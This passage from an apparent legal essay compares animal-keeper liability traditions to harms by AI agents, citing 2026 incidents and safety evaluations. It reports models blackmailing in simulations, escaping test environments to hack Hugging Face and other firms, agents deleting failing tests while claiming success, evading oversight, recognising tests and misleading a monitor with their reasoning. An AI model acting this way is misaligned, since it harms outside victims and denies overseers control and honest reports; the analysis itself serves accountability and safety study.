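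Joint liability needs a limit when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model. Otherwise a wealthy developer would end up paying for harm caused by anyone's modifications to its model. In *Ross*, a man was badly hurt when a borrowed ladder collapsed under him, and the Supreme Court of Louisiana held that the ladder's owners had kept custody of its structure after lending it. Their duty covered only defects that arose before the loan. A similar limit would make the original developer liable for dispositions the model had on release, and whoever fine-tuned it liable for those they added.

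With an AI system, unlike a bottle, the original weights still exist after the accident, so an expert can give the warehouse task to both the original model and the fine-tuned version. The developer should share the loss if both break into the booking system, but not if only the fine-tuned version does. For a hosted model, this test is possible only if the developer has kept the version that did the damage.

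Gabison and Xian note that providers cannot anticipate how customers will use their agents, so they cannot quantify the risks and do not want to take them on. They suggest that providers and users divide these risks by contract. A contract can settle who reimburses whom, but it should not reduce what either owes to people who did not sign it. Large developers may also use their bargaining power to pass the whole cost to small deployers, which Interface says is already a problem in AI supply chains.

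### Open weights and animals set free

Publishing a model's weights is more like giving away puppies than opening a cage. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and that person controls what their copy is told and allowed to do. They are therefore in the position of a puppy's new keeper, while the developer still has the original model, as a breeder still has the parents.

Unlike a breeder, who can refuse a buyer who seems unfit and might take back a dangerous puppy, a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who downloads them or recall the copies. It also gives up the ability to monitor, update or shut down all of those copies. If it knows that the model has a dangerous disposition, it is more like an owner who turns a dangerous animal loose. The Majalla and Louisiana's code of 1825 both treated such owners harshly.

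Theft can end a keeper's custody. In the 1941 case that established the French test of custody, a thief had taken a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The court held that the doctor was no longer the car's keeper, because he had lost its use, direction and control. Likewise, a thief who ran a model's stolen weights would have custody of its behaviour, though the developer might still be keeper of its structure, or liable in negligence for poor security. If a model copied itself out of the developer's systems and nobody else took charge of it, the better comparison would be an escaped animal, for which a French keeper remains liable.

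### Agents with nobody in charge

Some agents may end up with nobody who has custody of their behaviour. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines what happens when an agent's owner dies. Its agents run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain and no single party can switch off. They earn cryptocurrency and use it to pay for their own computing. Agents on a system called Spore.fun have worked in roughly this way since 2024. If the owner dies or loses the access keys, the agent keeps running until its money runs out, and anyone can revive it by sending more.

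Hu and Fangting call these agents feral because people made them for human purposes and then stopped supervising them. The term is more exact than the Harvard framework's comparison to foxes and wolves, which were never domesticated. Hu and Fangting point out that feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because they are defective. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

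When an agent's owner dies, the heirs may be easy to find, but without the keys they have no use, direction or control of the agent, so French law would not treat them as its keepers. In the matplotlib case, by contrast, the operator was alive and could have stopped the agent, but the victim could not name them. Divided custody would still leave a keeper after the owner's death, since the developer of the underlying model would remain keeper of its structure. This is less helpful if the agent has since switched models or changed itself through further training.

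Hu and Fangting answer with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, under which every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir does not claim the agent after the owner's death, registered humans vote on a new owner, and if that fails, the agent passes to a common body. They also describe ways to defeat this rule. Criminals could forge proof of death to take agents from living owners, and a valuable agent would give someone a motive to kill its owner. An agent could also pay people to pass identity checks for it, invent a human heir and in effect inherit itself. Stricter checks would make a convincing false identity more valuable. These attacks are imagined, so they identify possible weaknesses in such a rule without showing how often it would fail.

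Existing identification schemes are more modest. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents a portable identity and a record of their reputation. Kolt describes proposals for real-time monitoring, logs, and identifiers that reveal an agent's involvement in an activity. An identifier helps a victim only if it leads to a person, and careless or dishonest operators will use one only if they have to. Hu and Fangting suggest that pressure could come from websites, which can refuse to list an agent, and from companies that issue digital currencies, which can freeze its funds, even if nobody can delete the agent.

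Section 6 of England's Animals Act has a rule that would suit many of these cases. A person who gives up or loses an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. Someone who takes possession of the animal only to prevent damage, or to return it to its owner, does not become its keeper just by doing so. A similar rule for AI would keep operators liable for agents they abandoned. It would also protect a security researcher who seized an agent's wallet to stop the agent.

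The English rule gives a victim little if the last keeper died with no assets. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better, because the insurer could still pay claims after the owner's death, and an AI agent that pays for its own computing could also pay the premiums.

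## What evaluations reveal about a model's dangerous dispositions

A keeper learns a dog's habits by living with it or from neighbours who complain, while an AI developer learns about a model mainly by testing it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of disposition tests, so the claim can be no sounder than the tests.

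### How a disposition evaluation works

Testers give the model a task, some tools and a situation in which it could do harm. They run this scenario many times because the model's output varies. People, or more often another AI model working from written criteria, then read the record of each run and mark whether the harmful act occurred. The result is a rate, such as 31 harmful runs in 100.

A single test run isn't enough to establish a model's dispositions. During a 2026 test, one of Anthropic's research models was attacking another company's system and stopped after identifying the system as real. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays.

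In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in a simulated company, with ordinary jobs such as managing corporate email. The scenario included a threat to the model, such as a plan to replace it, and an opportunity to blackmail someone. Nobody told the models to do anything harmful. In 100 runs per model, all five models in the main comparison resorted to blackmail in roughly 80% of runs or more. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described other failures in simulated work, including agents that altered records or hid a code change, and reported that later models had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

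In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to replace invented scenarios with real ones. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures they would compare them with.

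The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

### Harm to real systems in 2026

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began during an OpenAI test of how well two models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and searched for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

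The test measured capability, so its scores did not show whether the models would attack an outsider. OpenAI built a test of that disposition only afterwards, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that, because the tasks were hard, the models had resorted to strategies their developers did not want.

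On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, and it found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

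Anthropic's tests before release had revealed only milder forms of the two tendencies it now blames, which are explaining away inconvenient evidence and pursuing a task recklessly. Claude Fable 5, for example, had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after describing it as unethical. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

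Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta said that Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for it, had mistakenly given the model internet access. The mistake explains how the model could reach the other company but not why it attacked, which a disposition test is supposed to find out.

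Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and, in other cases, worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. But the report also covers the company's everyday use of Claude, so these actions are harder to dismiss as a product of hacking exercises.

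Coding agents misbehave in ordinary use too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in around 2% of them. Severe cases of misrepresenting success were about as common. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

### A test built from the incidents

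Anthropic then built a disposition test from its incidents. An automated AI auditor simulates the internet and gives the model a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the permitted limits. A run counts as severely harmful if the model takes any of several actions, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Each model had 150 runs, so the margin of error on the two lower figures is about seven or eight percentage points. Both newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but the difference between them is too small to rank them.

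The company also replayed the original incidents with small changes to find out what had triggered the models' behavior. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the figure, but adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. Mythos 5, by contrast, kept going as the evidence that the company was real grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

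This is the kind of detail that Maimonides wanted about an ox that gores at the sound of a ram's horn. Both companies' findings also suggest that impossible tasks are a trigger. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

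### Teeth, growls and bites

A high score on a hacking test shows only that a model can do harm, just as an animal's teeth show only that it can bite. Developers can use the score to estimate how much damage an attack could do, and therefore how strictly to contain the model.

The blackmail tests and Anthropic's recreated exercise are more like growls, because the model did the harmful thing, or its simulated equivalent, and nobody was hurt. Such results still matter, since courts in New York and England have accepted growling as evidence that an owner knew his dog was dangerous. A closer comparison is a dog that lunges at a dummy dressed as a postal carrier. If it did so in 82% of trials, most owners would keep it away from the front door. Fable 5's price-fixing was a much weaker warning sign, and few people would have predicted a break-in from it.

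The attacks on Hugging Face and on the companies that Claude entered were like an animal's bites. They had real victims, so what a developer learns from them does not depend on whether a simulation was convincing. The actions in Anthropic's October report were closer to snaps that did little damage. Most of what Zhang found was agents misleading their own users about finished work, which does not show that they are dangerous to strangers.

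OpenAI could compare its models to a dog that bit while unmuzzled, since they were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The 100-fold reduction supports this argument for ChatGPT. It does not apply to future tests without safeguards, which OpenAI has to run to measure what its models can do.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a harmful act. If its true rate of harmful acts were 0.3% per run, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%. If people later run the model 10 million times in similar circumstances, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 30,000 harmful acts.

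Clean test runs give only an upper limit on the rate of harmful events, and the true rate may be zero. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of clean runs, so testers would need 30 million clean runs to lower it to one event in 10 million. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

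If an evaluation finds one harmful run in 1,000, the best estimate of the harm rate is 0.1%, or 10,000 harmful events in 10 million runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 250 to 56,000 events, and even the lower figure means many victims. A dog that lunges at one visitor in a thousand may die before it hurts anybody, but the developer of a widely used model with the same rate can be almost certain that someone will be hurt, provided the test resembles real use.

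A model that rarely misbehaves on average can still be dangerous in particular conditions, as Anthropic's records show. The company found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them. Yet when the company recreated the conditions in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, the model acted harmfully in four runs out of five. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since many of the 141,000 runs involved other models and few would have reproduced those conditions. Similarly, an ox that gores only on the Sabbath would look fairly safe when averaged over the week, but it would still be dangerous on Saturdays.

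### Contrived scenarios

A developer can object that a harmful result came from an artificial situation. Anthropic says its own rates are probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce, because its auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. A court therefore cannot infer from a rate of 31% in this exercise how many customers' agents will attack someone.

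The work on real conversations suggests that the choice of scenario matters a lot. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by half or more between one OpenAI model and the next. Their simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. A set of prompts chosen because they had previously made models misbehave got only 7 right, about what chance would give. The simulation's advantage appeared when behaviour changed substantially, but overall it was no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

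These results weaken contrived tests as forecasts of how often harm will happen, but not much as evidence that a disposition exists. An owner who sees his dog attack the dummy cannot tell how many postal carriers it will bite this year, but he now has evidence that it is disposed to attack.

Tests based on real failures are less open to this objection. OpenAI paused internal use of another model, designed to work for long periods, after incidents involving that model. It turned the failures into new tests, and improving the model's results on them made its behaviour safer in actual use. But developers can write such tests only after a near miss or the model's equivalent of a dog's first bite.

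### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests, which put Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios where it could attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

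Models can usually recognise a test easily. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to other copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classed between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of conversations from the simulation. The simulation's low rate is one of the strongest arguments for the method.

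The problem persists in current models. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating an audit as a test and acting differently because of it. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and 43% scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no indication of whether treating audits as tests made the model behave better or worse.

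Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents react when they meet a warning or restriction during a long task. All six models they tested behaved worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a wrong explanation made its behaviour worse. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would otherwise have respected.

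If a model recognised that it was being tested, its disposition could be more or less dangerous than the result suggests, and neither a claimant nor a developer can assume the answer that suits them. Someone would have to measure the gap for the model in question, as OpenAI says it has begun to do.

If a model cannot reliably tell a test from reality, its willingness to do harm in what it takes for a test is a dangerous disposition. In every run of Anthropic's recreated exercise in which a model did severe harm, its reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. A developer might say that this proves only that the model attacks simulations, but during the real incident Mythos 5 also stated repeatedly, and wrongly, that it was in a simulation. The Jerusalem Talmud's Sabbath ox similarly mistook its neighbours for strangers because of their clothes, and the mistake did not lessen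 the injuries of the people it gored.

### New versions, copies and fine-tunes

By the time a claim reaches court, the developer will probably have replaced the model it tested. Anthropic's results show how quickly dispositions can change between versions and how much the findings depend on the test scenario. The second test in the table gave models coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking the limits of a simulated test environment.

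| Claude model | Severe harm in the recreated hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Judging Mythos 5 by the results for Opus 4.8 would have meant badly underestimating its danger, and judging Mythos 5.1 by the results for Mythos 5 would have meant overestimating it. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the test environment, but it did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises, so a model's good behavior in one kind of situation doesn't show that it will behave well in another. A bad result for an old version is still a good reason to run the same test on the new one.

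Fine-tuning can create a disposition that the original model lacked. Anthropic ran eight of its models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat more readily on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The error range of about 26% to 52% suggests around 50 runs. If the other models had as many runs, their true attack rates could still be nearly 6%, even though no attacks were observed.

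A single model name can cover more than one candidate for release. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first version's training included some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's disposition tests, though within the variation the company was used to, and employees found it much more usable. The lower scores were a warning sign, as a growl is in a dog, but one so faint that Anthropic could reasonably take it for noise. The company released the second version and now regards leaving out those exercises as a mistake.

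It isn't obvious what a record should belong to. The easiest case is identical copies with the same instructions and tools. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an incident involving agents built on different companies' models and asks how many AI actors took part. One could count 18 separate agents, each with its own tasks and memory, or treat agents that acted together as one. The paper calls the link between an AI system's actions and the human it acts for "thin" identity.

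Thin identity helps a victim find an agent's keeper, but it does not establish whether one agent's behaviour is evidence about another. That depends on how much training, instruction and information the two share. At Hugging Face, agents running on two different models passed discoveries to each other, and OpenAI counts these messages among the causes of the attack. An agent that would have behaved well alone may have joined in because of the messages it read. Some of the record is therefore evidence about the group rather than about any single agent, much as the danger from the seven Jack Russells in the English case came from the pack.

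### Who in the company knew

A dog usually has one or two people who know its habits, but in a company the employee who sees a warning about a model may not be the one who decides what to do with it. The months before the Hugging Face attack are unusually well documented. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and, for the events of 17 July, on Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
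|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
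| 7 July | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed an attack, to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. It also accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter and describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

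England's Animals Act treats the knowledge of an employee in charge of an animal as the keeper's own. By analogy, OpenAI knew by 27 June at the latest that its agents were operating outside their limits, if the responders who investigated the alert count as in charge of them. The team that noticed the behaviour in May is a harder case, because noticing it does not by itself put a team in charge of the agents. What each group knew also matters. Staff had seen agents operate outside their limits, but before July they had not seen an attack on another company on the scale of the one that followed.

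OpenAI had some information in its files that nobody there knew about. After the attack, it reviewed old training records and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch during one of the training runs behind the research model. In some cases the training process had rewarded them for it. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review.

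These records resemble the camera footage that the Goodfellows may never have watched. A developer that didn't read its transcripts could argue that it had no reason to know of the danger, though a New York jury might decide that it should have looked. No company can employ enough people to read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so the realistic question is whether it ran a reasonable automated search.

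Automated searches can also fail. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A developer relying on that monitor could have had a complete record of the attack and still been honestly unaware of it.

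An outside tester may also know about a model's dangerous behavior. A partner built the exercises in which all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred, Irregular ran Meta's tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. If a tester sees a model attack someone and tells the developer, the developer knows. If the tester doesn't report it, the developer may not know, just as a dog's owner may not know that the dog snapped at a customer if the kennel never mentions it.

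OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about how its models behave often comes from private user data that only the developer holds. Someone harmed by an agent may therefore need the developer's internal files to show what it knew. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had also sent the company a subpoena.

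## One AI incident decided under each tradition's rules

A freight company hires an AI agent from its developer for a year and tells it to match delivery notes with invoices. One night a note is missing. The agent looks for it in the systems of a warehouse the company has never dealt with, gets past the login and overwrites the warehouse's stock records. Rebuilding them costs the warehouse 1,000,000.

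The developer owns the agent and decides when to update or retire it. The freight company, as deployer, chooses its tasks and permissions and can stop it. A court might divide these roles differently, but here they stay the same in four versions of the facts:

- Clean record: no test had shown such behaviour, and neither company was careless.
- Published finding: the developer's evaluation found the behaviour in 2 of 1,000 runs. The developer published the result and the deployer read it, but neither took any precautions.
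- Hidden finding: the evaluation found the same thing, but the developer did not tell the deployer.
- Failed safeguards: both companies knew of the finding, blocked the agent's access to outside systems and installed an automatic stop. The agent got out through a flaw that no reasonable engineer would have found, and it ignored the stop command.

The table treats the agent as an animal and the records as property. It leaves out ordinary negligence claims, which would probably fail given the clean record. "Either" means the warehouse can collect the whole sum from whichever company it chooses, but only once.

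| Rule | Clean record | Published finding | Hidden finding | Failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish law, if the finding counts as a warning | Deployer, up to 500,000 | Deployer, 1,000,000 | Developer, 1,000,000 | Nobody |
| Majalla, agent acting alone | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Majalla, agent "ridden" by the deployer | Deployer, 1,000,000 | Deployer, 1,000,000 | Deployer, 1,000,000 | Nobody |
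| French article 1243 | Deployer, 1,000,000 | Deployer, 1,000,000 | Deployer, 1,000,000 | Deployer, 1,000,000 |
| BGB section 833, pet | Either, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 |
| BGB section 833, working animal | Nobody | Deployer and perhaps developer, 1,000,000 | Developer, 1,000,000 | Nobody |
| US Restatement or Animals Act, wild kind | Either, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 |
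| US Restatement, tame kind | Nobody | Either, 1,000,000 | Developer, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 |
| Animals Act, tame kind | Nobody, with an exception discussed below | Either, 1,000,000 | Developer, 1,000,000 | Either, 1,000,000 |

### Where knowledge changes the result

Knowledge matters most under the American and English rules for tame animals. The warehouse is fully compensated only because the developer knew about two bad runs in 1,000. Each keeper's liability depends on what that keeper knew, so the developer that hid the finding owes the full amount, and a deployer that never heard of it owes nothing. Publishing the finding wouldn't reduce what the developer owes, but it would let the warehouse sue the deployer too.

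A developer might object that a rate of 0.2% does not make damage "likely", as the Animals Act requires. But if the agent does 500 such tasks a year, and the test resembles real use, the chance of at least one break-in that year is about 63%. The warehouse also doesn't have to prove that damage was likely, because the requirement is met if damage of this kind, should it occur, was likely to be severe.

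Safeguards are no defence under either rule. Courts in Washington State have held for more than a century that an owner who knows his animal is vicious is liable "regardless of his endeavors" to restrain it. A California jury instruction published by Justia makes owners of unusually dangerous animals responsible "no matter how carefully" they guard them.

Jewish law gives the opposite answer when strong safeguards fail, at least on the usual reading, which Sefaria's notes take from the Shulchan Aruch, a sixteenth-century code. There is some doubt about the developer, because in the printed text of Maimonides' *Damages to Property*, a person who guards someone else's animal excellently owes nothing, but its owner is still liable. A letter attributed to Maimonides calls the line about the owner a mistake. If the letter is not genuine, the developer, as the owner, might owe something even though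 the deployer is excused.

If the safeguards had been only ordinary, Maimonides would still excuse the owner of a warned ox, but the fifteenth-century commentator Bartenura, in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9*, makes him pay half the damages. Bartenura adds that slaughtering a warned ox to remove the danger is a religious duty, even though the law lets the owner keep it. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to withdraw the model.

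Jewish law also distinguishes more finely than the other systems between how much a person who hires or borrows an animal knows about it. A borrower who knows that the owner has been formally warned about an ox takes the owner's place and pays in full. If he did not know that the ox gored, he pays nothing, because he never agreed to guard such a difficult animal. If he knew that it gored but not that the owner had been warned, he and the owner pay half each, a division that also appears in the Talmud (Sefaria's text of Bava Kamma 40a). A deployer that had heard rumours about the agent but had not seen the evaluation might therefore owe 500,000, with the developer owing the rest.

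All this assumes that an evaluation can count as a warning, which the rabbis' rules, read strictly, do not allow. They required three gorings, but there were only two bad runs, and no court warned the developer. A developer could also compare its test scenario to the bullring, since bulls trained to fight do not become "warned" by goring each other. If the finding does not count, the agent is treated as an unwarned ox, and the warehouse can recover no more than 500,000 even after publication.

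The warehouse may recover much less than half its loss, because the value of the ox caps the payment. In *The Laws of Damage to Property*, Maimonides lets the owner answer a larger claim with "Here is the ox that caused the damage. Take it and depart." If the ox is the deployer's configured copy of the agent, and that copy would sell for 80,000, the warehouse gets 80,000. If the ox is the underlying model, which is worth far more than 500,000, the warehouse gets the full 500,000. The first reading is more natural because only one copy did the damage, but it leaves almost no deterrent. Unlike a farmer who hands over his ox, a developer can replace the copy for next to nothing.

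Under the Majalla, the developer's prior knowledge does not make it liable unless a local resident has warned it. Without a warning, it would be liable only if its staff watched the agent overwrite the records and let it continue. If the developer publishes its finding, somebody may read it and demand that the agent be restrained, and a developer that ignored the demand would owe 1,000,000 for the next break-in. If it hides the finding, nobody has any reason to complain. The rule worked in a village where everyone could see which bull gored, but it rewards secrecy when only the owner can see the danger.

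### Where control decides

In the Majalla's other row, the result depends on whether giving an agent a task is like riding a horse. If it is, the deployer would pay even with a clean record, as a rider does when the horse tramples something. The deployer would avoid liability only if the safeguards failed, because an agent that ignores the stop command is like a horse its rider can't control. The comparison with an animal acting alone fits the facts better, because nobody was steering the agent that night or had sent it to the warehouse.

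Liability under French law also depends on control, but more generally. The deployer had the use, direction and control of the agent, so the deployer pays in all four versions. The result is harshest in the hidden-finding version, where the deployer must pay the warehouse 1,000,000 and then try to recover the money from the developer that deceived it. Knowledge matters only in that second claim. If the developer is insolvent, the deployer bears the loss.

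### Where neither matters

If the agent is treated as a pet under German law, or as a wild animal under English or American law, the warehouse collects 1,000,000 regardless of what the companies knew or how well they controlled the agent. In Germany, the Lifescape Project explains, an animal can have more than one keeper, so both companies could be keepers. The developer could be one because it makes the lasting decisions and earns the rent, and the deployer because it uses the agent in its business.

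Fault can still affect who bears the loss in the end. Under section 840 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, if a third party is also responsible for harm by an animal, that person, rather than the keeper, ultimately bears the whole loss. If a criminal had tricked the agent into entering the warehouse's systems, the two companies would still have to compensate the warehouse, but they could recover the full amount from the criminal if they found him.

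### Pet or working animal

Both companies use the agent to earn money, so a German court would probably compare it to a working animal. If the agent has a clean record, this saves them 1,000,000, because they can prove they took reasonable care. A family that used the same agent to sort its household bills would owe the full amount. Von Danwitz (2016), in *Ungeklärte Fragen im Rahmen des § 833 BGB*, argues that the criteria behind section 833 are no longer convincing for animals and that the section needs reform. They seem even less convincing for software that is the same whether a business or a family uses it.

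This row's rule is hardest to apply when the finding was published. The deployer read about the break-ins and did nothing, so it can hardly claim to have been careful. The developer can say that it warned its customer, but the warehouse can reply that a careful developer would have retrained the agent or restricted its access. The rule is easier to apply when the finding was hidden, because only the developer had reason to take special precautions.

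If a court decided that AI agents were wild, the companies would lose the defence even though they used the agent for business.

### Wild or tame, normal or abnormal

Classifying the agent as wild matters most in Jewish, American and English law, because it makes the evaluation irrelevant. Maimonides lists five animals, including the wolf, the lion and the bear, that count as warned from birth even if tamed, and adds snakes that bite. If an AI agent were classed with these animals, the deployer would owe 1,000,000 on the clean record instead of at most 500,000.

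Jewish law can reach the same figure without calling the agent wild. An ordinary ox also counts as warned from the start for things that oxen normally do, such as eating fodder or breaking pots as it walks. Getting round obstacles may be normal for agents, in which case overwriting the records is more like treading on pots than goring. The owner then pays in full if the damage happens on the victim's property and nothing if it happens in a public place, where animals have a right to walk. The private server seems to count as the warehouse's property, so the warehouse would recover 1,000,000. It might recover nothing if it had kept the records in a database that anyone could edit. In *Hilchot Nizkei Mamon Chapter 7*, Maimonides excuses an owner who took ordinary care against this kind of damage, too.

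American law treats normal behaviour in the opposite way, since the owner of a tame animal is strictly liable only if the animal has an abnormal tendency. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (Siddoway, 2015), a ram attacked Jay Rhodes and broke several of his bones. Rhodes did not accuse the owner of negligence, but argued that owners of rams should always be strictly liable because everybody knows rams are dangerous. The Washington court disagreed, because this danger is normal in rams and comes with the temper that makes them useful for breeding.

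The developer of the freight agent could use the same argument. If rival agents also break into outside systems in about 2 of 1,000 runs, the tendency is normal for the category, and nobody pays under the Restatement's rule for tame animals in any of the four versions. The developer might add that agents are useful because of the same persistence that led to the break-in. But a developer would then be less likely to be liable the worse its competitors' products were, which is a poor reason to leave the warehouse with the loss. The argument is also weaker for AI than for rams, because the older Restatement excused stud animals partly on the ground that people have kept them since time immemorial, and AI agents are new.

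A comment in the current Restatement suggests that courts might one day avoid this problem by imposing strict liability for an unusually dangerous breed or sex, without proof that the owner knew anything about the individual animal. A court could treat a family of AI models as a breed. However, the court in Siddoway declined to impose this kind of liability for rams.

In England it could help the warehouse if AI agents in general break into systems when they cannot finish a task, as the normal behaviour of frightened horses helped Mirvahedy. If the developer knows that agents do this, it could owe 1,000,000 even though its own agent had a clean record (the exception in the table's last row). Much would depend on the comparison group. Section 11 of the *Animals Act 1971* defines "species" to include sub-species and varieties, so the lawyers could argue about whether to compare the agent with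 all AI agents or only with others built on the same model.

### Purely financial loss

The table would name far fewer liable parties if the records were not property. Section 833 of the BGB covers only death, injury and damage to a thing, and in German law a thing is a physical object. If the agent had wiped a disk that the warehouse owned, a court might count that as damage to the disk. If the records were on a cloud provider's computers, the warehouse would own nothing that the agent had damaged, and both German rows could change to "nobody". The Restatement raises the same difficulty because it limits its rule for tame animals to "physical harm".

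The Animals Act defines damage less strictly, but the textbook chapter *Animals* takes it to mean harm to people or property. In the chapter's example for the Act's separate rule on straying livestock, a farmer could not claim for money he loses when a disease outbreak stops him moving his cattle but kills none of them. The warehouse would face a similar objection if the agent had left its records intact but locked its staff out for a week, costing it 1,000,000 in sales.

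A claim for lost sales has a better chance under Article 1243 because the French text refers to damage without limiting the kind. Maimonides measures the loss by how much the damaged object has fallen in value, which leaves little room for such a claim.

This gap matters more for AI agents than for animals, because animals mostly cause physical harm, while agents work with data, money and words. Even if a German court treated the matplotlib agent as a pet and its operator as the keeper, Shambaugh could not claim under section 833 for the damage to his reputation.

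## What present law does with a developer's knowledge

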